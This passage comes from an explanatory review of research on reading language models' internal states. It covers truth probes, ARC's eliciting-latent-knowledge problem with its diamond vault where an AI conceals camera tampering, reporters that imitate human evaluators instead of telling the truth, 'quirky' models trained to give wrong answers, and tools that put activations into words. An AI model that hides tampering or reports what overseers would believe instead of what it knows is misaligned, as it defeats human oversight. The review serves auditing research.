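| Li and colleagues, catalogue numbers, Qwen | 0.989 | 0.944 | 0.991 |
| Li and colleagues, catalogue numbers, Llama | 0.971 | 0.915 | 0.975 |
| Li and colleagues, multiple choice, Qwen | 0.822 | 0.829 | 0.850 |
| Li and colleagues, multiple choice, Llama | 0.769 | 0.792 | 0.808 |
| Looped model, school mathematics | 0.731 | 0.745 | 0.797 |
| Reasoning traces, 4B model | 0.78 | 0.81 | not listed |
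| Code, DiffuCoder | 0.838 | 0.842 | not listed |
| Code, Qwen2.5-Coder | 0.703 | 0.677 | not listed |

On the catalogue numbers, a probe with an AUC of 0.944 improved the combined prediction by less than 0.002. On multiple-choice questions, the probes scored lower on their own but improved it more, by 0.028 for Qwen and 0.039 for Llama. A probe's own score is therefore a poor guide to how much it adds.

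How much the activations seem to add also depends on how fully the baseline uses the model's outputs. Llama tended to explain its multiple-choice answers, and the first baseline ignored those explanations. Activations seemed to add 0.060 over that baseline. Including the full response cut this by about a third, to 0.039, with the same activations. Leaving out token probabilities and repeated answers also made the probes look more useful, even though the combined prediction got worse.

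The mathematics result comes from *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), which studies a model that passes its activations through the same layers repeatedly. Adding activations to a baseline of length and confidence features produced a gain of 0.066. The paper acknowledges that this test is flawed because the cutoff point for each answer sometimes depended on where the reference answer appeared. On a separate logic task, the gain was 0.095 on one set of new questions. But once the baseline also included proof length and prompt length, the gain on a larger set of new questions was 0.032, with a confidence interval that included zero. The probe was partly detecting how hard the question was, as with the surface features in the work of Villuri and colleagues.

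*Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) compares a probe with a baseline that uses the text of a model's reasoning. The probe was better by 0.03 to 0.04, which was statistically clear but smaller than the margin the paper had set. For computer code, *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026) reports that a probe did slightly better than one model's own confidence but worse than another's.

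*Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) measured how much of a probe's signal remains after accounting for the model's confidence in its output. Across 14 models, an average of 60.3% of the signal disappeared. The rest could not be recovered from the outputs, and the amount depended on the model's architecture and training. This leaves more room for concealed information than most of the figures in the table suggest, and because the amount varies, a result for one model may not hold for another.

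### How far this applies to recalling facts

Villuri and colleagues did not test factual recall or any other task with natural data. Their logic questions include all the necessary information in the premises and allow two answers, so there is one margin and one threshold to correct. A factual question like "Who wrote *Lolly Willowes*?" has thousands of possible answers. Subtracting the same number from every answer's score would leave the probabilities unchanged, so a correction that moved "Sylvia" above "Virginia" would have to treat the two names differently. Choosing that correction would require some information about which name is right.

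If we ask the model whether a proposed author is correct, its answer again depends on a single margin. A misplaced threshold still cannot explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because their measure depends only on the order of the answers to a question, which a constant offset does not change. The concealed part of the logic results does bear on their finding. It was nearly zero at 8 billion parameters, whereas the gap for factual recall was substantial in models of about that size. Uneven training alone probably does not explain this contrast, since Villuri and colleagues also compared a trained probe with an untrained margin. The ceiling in the logic task may explain some of it, and recalling a fact may differ from checking an argument.

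*Masked by Consensus* provides some independent evidence for such a difference. It found that a model's own activations have a small advantage over other models' activations on factual questions where the models disagree, but no advantage in mathematics. The advantage on factual questions grew in the later layers, as one would expect if each model were retrieving its own stored facts. Tests on logic and mathematics may therefore understate what activations can add for recall.

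Li and colleagues' catalogue-number task is a weak test of recall. An answer counted as correct if every number in it existed in the catalogue, even if it was the wrong number for the technique. The same numbers could also appear in both the training and test data, so the baseline could learn which ones were invented. For Qwen, the number alone predicted the label with an AUC of 0.983. The gain from activations was tiny mostly because the task was so easy for the baseline.

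*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (Kazei, 2026) tested a probe on ordinary factual questions and found large differences between models. The probe read the activations just before the first word of the answer and predicted whether the answer would be right. For Qwen3-1.7B, it was at most about 3 percentage points more accurate than a classifier given only features of the question, which is within the noise. For Llama 3.2 3B, the advantage was 21 to 25 points on two standard question sets. Size does not explain this difference, because the result for Qwen3-4B was within 2 points of the result for Qwen3-1.7B. Kazei points out that Llama's developers trained it to refuse questions it tended to answer confidently and wrongly, and that the reports on the other models describe no such step.

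Output probabilities also did little to distinguish Qwen3-1.7B's correct answers from its other responses. The tokens of correct answers had an average probability of about 0.90, compared with about 0.86 for the other responses, and the two ranges overlapped heavily. If neither the probabilities nor the activations reveal much, the facts are more likely to be absent from the model than hidden in it. The same may be true of the errors that Cheang and colleagues trace to learned associations, where the activations largely resemble those of correct answers.

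The Llama result shows that activations can contain much more information than the question does, but that study did not compare them with the model's output probabilities. A decisive test would rank right and wrong answers to the same factual question, as Gekhman and colleagues did, and train the output-based scores on the same labels as the probe, as Li and colleagues did. None of these studies did both.

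## Can a method trained on checkable facts be trusted on uncheckable ones?

Good training results alone don't show that a method can be trusted on uncheckable facts. When people label facts they can check, a probe that detects truth and a probe that detects what people would believe fit the labels equally well. The two probes differ only where people are mistaken, which is where an auditor most needs the probe. In experiments, probes trained on easy questions often work on harder questions of the same kind. They work less reliably on different kinds of question, and no method is guaranteed to carry over.

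### Two reporters that fit the same data

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) set out the problem in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report for the Alignment Research Center (ARC). They imagine a building called the SmartVault that protects a diamond. An AI system predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions by the building's machinery. It then searches for actions whose predicted video people would rate highly.

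Many of these action sequences are too complicated for a person to follow. One might let a thief put a screen in front of the camera and leave with the diamond, while the predicted video still looked fine. But the system could hardly predict what the camera would show after the theft unless its internal computation reflected the tampering. The problem is how to extract that information.

Christiano and his co-authors add a second output to the system, called a reporter, which uses the same internal computation as the video prediction to answer questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People can train the reporter only on situations they understand, including clumsy tampering that anyone would notice. They have to hope that it also answers correctly when the tampering is invisible. A linear probe is a very simple reporter and a verbalizer is a more elaborate one, so both face this problem.

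At least two reporters would pass this training. The direct translator translates the system's representation of where the diamond is into human terms. The human simulator uses the predicted video to infer what a person watching it would believe.

| What happens | What a viewer believes | Direct translator | Human simulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody breaks in | Diamond is safe | Safe | Safe |
| A thief takes the diamond in full view | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
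| A thief tapes a crooked photograph over the lens | Diamond is gone | Gone | Gone |
| A thief installs a perfect screen | Diamond is safe | Gone | Safe |

People can label the first three rows, and both reporters get them right. The reporters differ only on the last row, which a person watching the video would label wrongly. When the training labels contain mistakes, the human simulator even fits the data better than the direct translator does, because it reproduces those mistakes.

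Something similar could happen with a truth probe on a language model. If a researcher trains one on statements such as "Paris is the capital of France" and on false counterparts, the true statements are also the ones most people believe, so the probe might learn to detect common opinion instead of truth. A linear probe only computes a weighted sum, so it could do this only if the model's activations already represent common opinion. They may well do so, because the model learned from human writing. Adding correctly labelled popular misconceptions to the training set would rule out a probe for common opinion, but not one for expert opinion.

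Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, turned this argument into theorems. They call an answer truthful if it matches the world. They call it honest if it is the answer that the system's own model of the world makes most probable. In symbols, an answer *y* to a question about *Y* is honest if

Pr(*Y* = *y* | what the system observes) ≥ Pr(*Y* = *ŷ* | what the system observes)

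for every alternative *ŷ*. During training, an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess.

If the evaluator makes mistakes that the system can learn to predict, every system that earns the highest possible reward will simulate the evaluator instead of answering honestly. Even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training, the result may still be a simulator if the evaluator would err in some other situation and nothing in the procedure favours one top-scoring system over another. Friedl and colleagues give the example of a model that learns to judge code from an engineer's correct labels. It may learn to predict whether the code works or whether the engineer would approve it, and these differ when a bug is too subtle for the engineer to spot.

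The theorems do not give the probability of the bad outcome. They also apply only to training that rewards behaviour, so they do not rule out methods that examine or constrain what happens inside the model.

### Better labels

Christiano and colleagues test each possible remedy with a game in which a builder proposes a training strategy and a breaker describes a situation where it would fail. One coherent failure, however unlikely, defeats the strategy. This standard is much stricter than the one engineers usually apply, so a defeated strategy could still work most of the time, though without a guarantee.

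One remedy is to have the operator who tampers with the camera label the result. Suppose the camera has 100 software flaws that a person could think of. The operator exploits flaw 9, while an observer considers only flaws 12, 17 and 90 and concludes that the diamond is safe. The operator's label is "gone", so a reporter that imitates this observer gets the case wrong, but one that imitates an observer who checks all 100 flaws gets it right. That second reporter will still fail if the AI system exploits a physical effect that no human knows about.

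People could also use AI assistants to learn more about the world and so label harder cases. Even assuming for the sake of argument that the assistants are honest and capable, ARC finds that the vault's AI could still know things that people and their assistants couldn't learn with similar resources. This is because training a network to predict things may take far fewer resources than doing science that people can follow. ARC compares a future version of AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, with a system that could also explain why each protein folds as it does. The second might take many more resources to train.

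### Penalising the wrong reporter

If labels cannot separate the two reporters, developers could try to favour the direct translator on other grounds. The ARC report discusses five penalties they might add to training.

| What the penalty discourages | Why it might favour the direct translator | How it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Complexity | The simulator has to contain a whole model of human reasoning | If the AI's internal model is large enough, translating it is more complex still |
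| Long computation | The translator can look up what the AI has already worked out | Imitating a person may have a roughly fixed cost, while the cost of translation grows with the AI |
| Use of late steps in the AI's computation | The simulator needs the finished video | The AI's early steps may already reveal that no viewer will notice anything |
| Compatibility with many different AIs | The translator fits the internals of one AI, while the simulator needs only a video | The simulator could include a check that makes it output nonsense for any other AI |
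| Inconsistent answers about similar scenes | The simulator reports tampering only where it is visible | The simulator could also learn to keep its answers consistent |

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" presents penalising computation as the most promising approach. An AI system has already inferred what is going on, and a direct translator can reuse those inferences. If the training questions were hard enough, this might always take less computation than imitating a person. The paper leaves open how to design such a dataset. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. Five years later, Friedl and colleagues stated the problem more precisely but did not solve it.

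Linear probes take the first two penalties to an extreme, since a weighted sum is about the simplest and fastest reporter there is. A linear probe cannot simulate human reasoning, but the target model may represent what someone believes, and the probe could read that instead of the truth. The first well-known attempt to find truth without labels ran into this problem.

### Searching for consistency instead of using labels

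Labels written by people are the source of the ambiguity, so Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, tried to do without them. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that a statement and its negation cannot both be true. For each yes-or-no question, they wrote one text that ended in "Yes" and one that ended in "No". A linear probe assigns these texts probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ of being true, and training minimises the average over all questions of

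*L* = [*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + [min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)]².

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to one. The second is small when at least one of them is close to zero, which stops the probe from assigning 0.5 to everything. Before training, the researchers subtracted the average "Yes" activation from every "Yes" activation and did the same for "No", so that the probe could not succeed just by detecting the last word.

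Take the question "Did Sylvia Townsend Warner write *Lolly Willowes*?" The table shows the loss for four invented pairs of probabilities.

| *p*⁺ | *p*⁻ | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.49 | 0.64 | 1.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

To get an answer, the method averages *p*⁺ and 1 − *p*⁻. The first row gives 0.85, which means "Yes", and the last row gives 0.15, which means "No", but both have the same loss. A probe that gets every question backwards therefore has the same loss as one that gets every question right. In their tests, the researchers used whichever orientation was more accurate. Choosing it this way requires labels after all, though they describe a way to avoid this in principle.

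CCS was tested on six models and ten datasets. Excluding one model that had been trained on most of those datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 62.8% for the models' ordinary answers. Moving the cut-off so that the models gave both answers equally often raised the accuracy of the ordinary answers to 67.2%, closing more than half of the gap with CCS. Villuri and colleagues later applied much the same correction to their logic questions. A probe trained on labels reached 83.7%.

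When Burns and colleagues put a series of wrongly answered questions before each new one, the accuracy of UnifiedQA, a question-answering model, fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. The model may still have represented the right answers while imitating bad ones, but models behaved similarly when the preceding answers were correct, so the unusual prompt may have caused the drop by itself. The prefix hardly affected most of the other models.

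### Many things besides truth are consistent

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that the CCS loss does not single out truth. A probe can reach zero loss by detecting only an arbitrary yes-or-no property of a question, such as whether the book's title begins with the letter L. Such a probe sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h*, where *h* is 1 if the title begins with L and 0 if it does not. The first term of the loss is then [*h* − *h*]² = 0, and the second is also 0 because one of the two probabilities is always 0.

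This proves that such probes exist, but not that a linear probe can express them or that training will find them. To see what happens in practice, the researchers randomly added either "Banana" or "Shed" to the end of each film review and tested the methods on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters. CCS and two other label-free methods now did no better than chance at telling positive reviews from negative ones. Many of the CCS probes instead sorted the reviews perfectly by the added word.

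Another experiment comes closer to ARC's human simulator. The researchers introduced Alice as an expert and randomly added either "Alice thinks it is positive" or "Alice thinks it is negative" to each review. The label-free methods predicted Alice's opinion instead of the review's sentiment. A model tuned to follow instructions showed the same effect clearly only when the prompt stated her opinion repeatedly and emphatically.

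In a subtler version, the prompt contained examples in which Alice always misclassified texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes, which differed only in their random starting values, then misclassified new texts about companies as Alice would have. The other two methods mostly remained accurate.

Farquhar and colleagues note that a probe in the film-review experiment could have succeeded by detecting whether two occurrences of "positive" or "negative" in the text matched, without representing anyone's beliefs. They still expect methods that come after CCS to have trouble distinguishing a person's beliefs from the truth. A coherent person's beliefs obey the same logical rules as the truth, so adding more rules will not separate the two. Representing what many different groups of people believe would also help a model predict text from the internet.

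*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) explains the failure by noting that subtracting the averages removes the most prominent difference between the paired texts, their last word, but the next most prominent difference need not be truth. This fits a result from Burns and colleagues, who got 70.1% accuracy, nearly as high as with CCS, by taking the direction in which the paired activations differed most and ignoring logical consistency.

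Probes trained on labels worked well in all of the experiments by Farquhar and colleagues. Labels therefore help to exclude distractions such as the word "Banana" and Alice's opinion, provided that people can label some examples correctly. Researchers can separately test how well such a probe works beyond its labelled examples by withholding some known answers during training and then checking the probe against them.

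### From easy questions to hard ones

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned eight language models on each of 12 tasks, producing 96 "quirky" models. They trained each one to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make a particular mistake when it contained the name Bob, so they knew both the correct answer and the error to expect.

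For addition, the mistake was to accept a sum only if its first digit was one too high, so in a Bob prompt the model should label "21 + 34 = 65" true and "21 + 34 = 55" false. For questions about authors, the mistake was to accept anyone with the right first name, so Sylvia Plath would count as the author of *Lolly Willowes*.

The researchers then trained probes only on the easiest quarter of the questions in Alice prompts and tested them on the hardest quarter in Bob prompts. For addition, they measured difficulty by the size of the smaller number. The test imitates an audit in which people can verify only easy answers that were given honestly, but want to use the probe on hard answers that may be false.

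They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

share recovered = (AUC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor).

The floor is an AUC of 0.53, from a probe that learned Bob's mistakes but was scored against the correct answers. The ceiling is 0.87, from a probe trained on correct answers in Alice prompts. The best type of probe reached 0.79, recovering about 75% of the gap between the two. When the prompts changed from Alice to Bob but the difficulty stayed the same, the share recovered was 89%.

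Probes in the middle layers mostly tracked the truth whatever the model was about to answer, while probes in later layers sometimes followed the model's wrong answers. Mallen and colleagues therefore used the earliest layer at which a probe came close to its best performance on the kind of question it was trained on. An auditor could apply the same rule without labels for any hard question.

Results varied widely around the 75% average. The best type of probe recovered 92% of the gap on whether a city is in the northern hemisphere, but 49% on subtraction and 40% on science questions. For authors and capital cities, the models barely learned Bob's mistakes, which left almost no gap to recover. The study therefore provides little evidence on whether probes can find the correct author's name when a model gives a false answer, although Gekhman and colleagues drew much of their evidence from facts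 of that kind.

CCS recovered 54% of the gap when the researchers trained it on the same easy questions, but only 15% when they trained it on all the questions, including those in Bob prompts. The main appeal of a method that needs no labels is that it can learn from questions nobody can answer, but here including those questions in training reduced its performance.

An auditor may not need the right answer if a tool can flag suspect ones. The researchers recorded probe scores at every layer for Alice's easy questions, then measured how far the scores for a new question departed from that pattern. This measure distinguished Bob's hard questions from Alice's with an average AUC of up to 0.95. But the AUC also reached up to 0.88 on questions about authors, where the model behaved much the same under both names, so part of the signal may have come from the name in the prompt rather than the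 false answer.

These results are encouraging, but the design favoured the probes. The researchers trained every model to give the correct answer under one name, which directly encouraged the models to compute it. A model that has never had to answer such questions may represent the truth in a less accessible form. The labels were also all correct, and Bob's mistakes followed simple rules. The experiment therefore shows that probes can avoid copying a model's false output, but it doesn't test whether they would avoid copying the mistaken beliefs of the people who write the labels.

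### From one kind of question to another

A probe for uncheckable facts may also have to work on subjects or types of task it wasn't trained on. In early work, Burns and colleagues trained CCS on Amazon product reviews and found that it averaged 71.8% accuracy across their datasets, slightly better than when they trained it separately on each. But for every test set, they chose whether a high score meant "true" or "false" by checking which gave better accuracy, so a probe that ranked answers backwards on a new task would have counted as a success. The labelled probes of Orgad and colleagues, as noted earlier, transferred poorly.

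In *Correctness Is a Direction*, Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause in five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For each of 50 questions, they subtracted the average activation for the wrong answers from the activation for the right one. The average of these 50 differences is a direction, a list of weights that can score any new answer as a linear probe does.

They compared directions by their cosine similarity, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are at right angles. In the first section's two-number example, the probe had the weights (1, −1). Suppose that on another task the right answers lie at (3, 3) and the wrong ones at (1, 1). The direction between the two groups is at right angles to the probe's direction, so the probe gives both groups a score of zero and cannot separate them.

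Armstrong and colleagues obtained directions from school science questions, from biology questions and from TruthfulQA, a test built around popular misconceptions. The highest cosine similarity between any two directions in the same model was 0.31, and most were below 0.17. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, when they used the science direction to choose answers on other tests. The baseline is choosing the answer the model gave the highest length-normalised probability.

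| Test | Qwen 1.5B | Gemma 2B | Llama 1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| Chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| World history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| Completing everyday sentences | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The science direction mostly helped on other school subjects, even history, but it did considerably worse than the model's own probabilities on sentence completion. Someone who could not check the answers could not have seen this from the scores alone.

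The low cosine between the science and biology directions (below 0.16) may reflect a poor estimate of the biology direction more than two separate notions of correctness. The science direction improved Qwen's biology accuracy by 20 points. The biology direction itself brought no improvement for Qwen, probably because the researchers had only a few labelled biology questions to estimate it from. The case for separate directions is stronger for TruthfulQA, whose own direction worked very well.

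TruthfulQA is also the most relevant test for ARC's problem, because its wrong answers are ones that many people believe. The science direction, which comes from questions where common belief and truth seldom conflict, helped only a little there. One possible explanation is that it partly tracks what sounds familiar, but there are others. For example, right answers on TruthfulQA tend to be more cautious than wrong ones, so the direction taken from TruthfulQA itself may partly detect tone.

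Even a change of format can make a direction stop working. When Armstrong and colleagues used the science direction to pick among five free-form answers a model had written to each trivia question, accuracy fell from 36.0% to 35.3%. Perfect choices would have reached 46.7%. They suggest taking the 50 labelled examples from the same kind of question and answer as the intended use, but an auditor has no such examples for facts that nobody can check.

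### Letting people do the generalising

Imitative generalisation avoids relying on how a network or a probe happens to generalise. Paul Christiano proposed the idea, and Beth Barnes explains it in *Imitative Generalisation (AKA ‘Learning the Prior’)*. We can train a model only on questions people can answer, so its answers to other questions depend on the built-in tendencies of neural networks. *Notes on Learning the Prior* identifies these tendencies as part of why it is hard to reward what we really want. Christiano instead proposes searching for a description of the world, written in a form people can use, and letting people apply it to the new questions.

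Call the description *z*. The search looks for the *z* that maximises

log Prior(*z*) + Σ log P(*y* | *x*, *z*).

Prior(*z*) is how plausible people find the description *z* before they see the data. P(*y* | *x*, *z*) is the probability that people who accept the description would assign to the actual outcome *y* in situation *x*. The sum runs over all the checkable cases. People then use the best description to answer uncheckable questions, and a model learns to imitate their answers so that people don't have to answer every question themselves.

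Suppose people have ten recordings from the vault and have later found out what happened in each. They consider three descriptions, with invented probabilities.

| Description | Plausibility | Probability given to each actual outcome | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The camera always shows what is in the room" | 0.5 | 0.70 | −4.3 |
| "A screen can fool the camera, but it makes the picture flicker" | 0.1 | 0.95 | −2.8 |
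| A list of the ten outcomes, presented as a law of nature | 0.000001 | 1.00 | −13.8 |

The description of the screen wins because it predicts the outcomes much better than the simple rule, although people find it less plausible at first. The list predicts the outcomes perfectly but loses because nobody would believe it. People can now look for flicker in recordings whose true outcome they do not know, and anyone who doubts their answers can read the assumption behind them.

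The method fails if the best description is too long for anyone to read, as a description of everything a large model has learned might be. Dividing the text among many readers or AI assistants helps only if they can judge each part separately. If a sentence on one page changes what a distant page implies, every part could look plausible while the whole is misleading.

A short description can fail too, if it is obscure. The best way to predict the vault's camera footage might be to run a certain simulation of particles. People could run it and predict every video correctly, but they still would not know whether the diamond was in the room, because the simulation does not label anything as a diamond or a thief. Christiano and colleagues call this an ontology mismatch, meaning that the AI and the people divide up the world differently. Somebody would have to work out which patterns of particles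 amount to a diamond, and a reporter trained to do so could again be a human simulator. ARC regards learning this mapping between an AI's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty of the problem.

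## How can an internal state be put into words?

Researchers can put an activation into words by calculating which tokens or labelled concepts it corresponds to, or by inserting it into a language model that writes a description. A description can express much more than a list of tokens, but the model that writes it may add information that the activation did not contain.

### Lists of tokens

The logit lens, which nostalgebraist (2020) described in *interpreting GPT*, applies a model's last scoring step to its earlier layers. It produces a ranked list of tokens for each layer and needs no training or labels.

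The blog post applies the lens to GPT-2, a model with 48 layers, as it processes a passage about GPT-3. At one point, the correct continuation of "aut" is "oregressive", which completes "autoregressive". The top token at an earlier layer is "oreceptor", which would make "autoreceptor", but in later layers it becomes "oregressive". Many of the other early predictions are also wrong but sensible.

The logit lens works because each layer adds its result to the activation it receives instead of replacing it, so the numbers tend to keep their meaning from layer to layer. In some models, their meaning drifts too much for the method to work. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (2023) reports that the logit lens failed to give plausible predictions for BLOOM and GPT-Neo. The tuned lens adds a learned correction for each layer.

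Both lenses are designed to show what the model would write next. The Jacobian lens, from *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), also covers what the model might write later. Its developers calculate how a small change in an activation would change the model's final activations at the same token and at all later ones. They average these effects over 1,000 prompts to get one table of numbers per layer:

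*J* = average of ∂*h*(final layer) / ∂*h*(this layer).

The lens multiplies an activation by *J* and then applies the model's usual scoring step to produce a list of words. When Claude Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, the lists included "halfway" and "done", although neither word was in the prompt or the answer.

The basic form of this lens can only list single tokens, so "Sylvia Townsend Warner" would appear as a fragment such as "Sylvia". Oracle Lens, a newer tool that *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs* (2026) uses for comparison, generates whole phrases.

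### Features with inferred labels

A sparse autoencoder is a small network that breaks activations into components called features. It learns a large dictionary of directions *d*₁, *d*₂ and so on, and rebuilds each activation *h* as

*h* ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + …,

where *b* is a constant and each *f* measures how active a feature is. Training favours accurate rebuilding with few active features, so most of the *f* values are zero for any one activation.

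This training needs no labels, but the features it produces have no names. A person or a language model has to read the passages that activate a feature most strongly and infer what they have in common. If those passages are about Virginia Woolf, Rebecca West and Stella Gibbons, the label could be "English women novelists" or "novelists between the wars". Testing the feature on passages about E. M. Forster would help decide between the two, but someone has to think of that test.

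The dictionary may also lack a feature for the concept that matters. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes an audit in which a sparse autoencoder had a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the model's motive for adding it.

### Inserting an activation into another prompt

Language models can summarise text in their prompts, and two methods from early 2024 use this ability to describe activations. Ghandeharioun, Caciularu and colleagues (2024), in *Patchscopes*, proceed in four steps:

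1. Run the target model on the original text and record an activation.
2. If necessary, convert the activation to suit a different model or layer.
3. Run a second prompt that contains a placeholder, such as "x", up to a chosen layer.
4. Replace the placeholder's activation with the recorded one and let the model continue writing.

The second prompt determines what kind of information the method extracts. One experiment tested how a model assembles a name, using a prompt with three names and their descriptions, followed by the placeholder. The experiment then inserted activations from the last token of "Diana, Princess of Wales". With activations from the first two layers, the model described a country in the United Kingdom. With layer 4 it described a royal title, and with layer 6 it described Diana herself. The model seems to combine the words of the name gradually, working back from "Wales".

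Chen, Vondrick and Mao (2024), in *SelfIE*, insert the activation into a request to summarise a message. They noticed that a model often keeps writing after it has expressed what the activation contains. Given an activation for Mount Everest, it might write "Mount Everest is a popular tourist attraction", although only the first two words come from the activation. To detect this, they compute a relevancy score for each word:

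relevancy = P(word | earlier words, with the activation) − P(word | earlier words, without it).

In a made-up example, "Everest" has a probability of 0.60 with the activation and 0.01 without it, so its relevancy is 0.59. After the words "Mount Everest is a popular tourist", "attraction" has a probability of 0.70 with the activation and 0.68 without it, so its relevancy is only 0.02.

The score cannot detect every addition. If an activation encodes only the title *Lolly Willowes* and the model itself supplies the author's name, "Sylvia" still gets a high relevancy score, because the model would not have written it without the activation. Ghandeharioun and colleagues acknowledge that computation after the insertion can add information. Moving the activation to a new prompt at least prevents the model from using the rest of the original text.

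### Training on questions with known answers

A model's first layers normally receive tokens, which are quite different from the activations in its middle layers. In *LatentQA*, Pan, Chen and Steinhardt (2024) argue that this makes it unreliable to insert those activations into a model that hasn't been trained to interpret them, so they trained a copy of the target model to answer questions about activations.

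To train the copy, the researchers needed activations they already knew something about. They put an instruction before an ordinary question, as in "Imagine you are a pirate. What color is the sky?" OpenAI's o1-preview then wrote questions and answers based on the instruction, such as "How will the assistant speak?" and "Like a pirate". The researchers recorded activations from layer 15 of Llama 3 8B, inserted them at the start of the copy, and trained it on 16,732 examples to answer the questions correctly.

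The copy could have learned simply to read the word "pirate" from the activations of the instruction. To prevent this, the researchers supplied only the activations of the text after the instruction in part of the training. The copy then had to infer the pirate instruction from the activations for "What color is the sky?"

One example shows that such answers can be useful but hard to interpret. The target model was told to pretend to be Claude Shannon, and a user asked it for a sentence containing the word "antidote". The trained copy, given only the activations from the user's request, answered that the model's most famous discovery was information theory. Those activations must have contained something about Shannon, unless the answer was a lucky guess. But the copy could have supplied the link from Shannon to information theory from its own knowledge.

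### Activation oracles

Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, extended this approach to a much wider range of questions. The prompt for an activation oracle gives the layer number, one placeholder for each activation, and a question in plain language. At each placeholder, the researchers add the target model's activation *v* to the oracle's own activation *h*, after adjusting its length:

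*h*′ = *h* + ‖*h*‖ × *v* / ‖*v*‖.

Here ‖*h*‖ is the length of *h*. If *h* is (3, 4), its length is 5, so an activation *v* of (0, 200) shrinks to (0, 5), and adding it to *h* gives (3, 9). The rescaling lets the oracle accept activations from any layer, but it discards their original lengths.

The researchers trained oracles on about a million examples of three kinds:

- **Questions about instructions**, taken from the LatentQA data.
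- **Yes-or-no questions**, such as whether a film review is positive or a statement is true, based on seven existing labelled datasets.
- **Predicting nearby text**, in which the oracle receives activations for up to 20 tokens and has to write up to 20 of the tokens before or after them. Any text can serve as training data for this task, so it needs no labels.

Training took 10 GPU-hours for an 8-billion-parameter model and 90 for a 70-billion-parameter model. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) later improved the training data, supplied activations from more layers and changed the formula for inserting them. They report marginal gains in capability but substantial gains in ease of use.

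Training is the main difference between oracles and the 2024 methods. *Faithful Activation Verbalization* (2026) reruns several of these methods with the same kind of input, a single activation from the last token. Its version of SelfIE copies the activation to five placeholders, while its versions of Patchscopes and LatentQA use one placeholder. The oracle adds the activation instead of replacing anything.

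An auditor has to know what to ask an oracle, and the question itself can suggest the answer. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues discuss a case in which Claude Opus 4.6 answered an English message in Russian. An auditor could ask an oracle whether the model took the user for a Russian speaker, but would have to suspect this explanation first. Even then, the oracle might give a plausible "yes" that wasn't based on the activation.

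### Natural language autoencoders

Natural language autoencoders (NLAs) describe an activation in words without needing a question or a known answer. Because nobody knows the correct description of an activation, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues judge a description by whether a second model can rebuild the activation from it.

An NLA consists of two models that start as copies of the target model. The first, the verbalizer, is given a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation replacing one token in that prompt. It writes a few short paragraphs. The second, the reconstructor, receives only this text. It has the target model's layers up to the one the activation came from, plus a learned linear step that converts its final activation into a reconstruction of the original activation.

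Training tries to minimise the average squared distance between the original activation *h* and the reconstruction *ĥ*:

*L* = average of ‖*h* − *ĥ*‖².

The researchers first scale all activations to length 1. To express the result on a more readable scale, they compare it with the error from always guessing the average activation, *h̄*:

FVE = 1 − *L* / (average of ‖*h* − *h̄*‖²).

FVE stands for fraction of variance explained. It is 0 if the reconstructions are no better than the average activation and 1 if they are perfect.

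Suppose there are only two activations, (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their average is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructions are (0.8, 0.6) and (0.6, 0.8), the squared error is 0.2² + 0.6² = 0.40 for each, so the FVE is 1 − 0.40/0.5 = 0.20. If the reconstructions improve to (0.96, 0.28) and (0.28, 0.96), the error falls to 0.08 and the FVE rises to 0.84. FVE only measures distances between lists of numbers, so an FVE of 0.84 does not mean that 84% of the statements in the text are true.

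### The warm start

An untrained verbalizer produces nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a token. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore first train both models on summaries. They cut off passages at random points and ask Claude Opus 4.5 which four or five features a language model would use to predict what comes next.

One passage, about a political purge in Korea in 1519, stops at "Annals of the Jos". According to Claude's summary, the name "Joseon" needs completing and the passage is a formal historical narrative. The verbalizer learns to write this summary from the target model's activation at that point, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this training stage, the fraction of variance explained (FVE) is typically 0.3 to 0.4.

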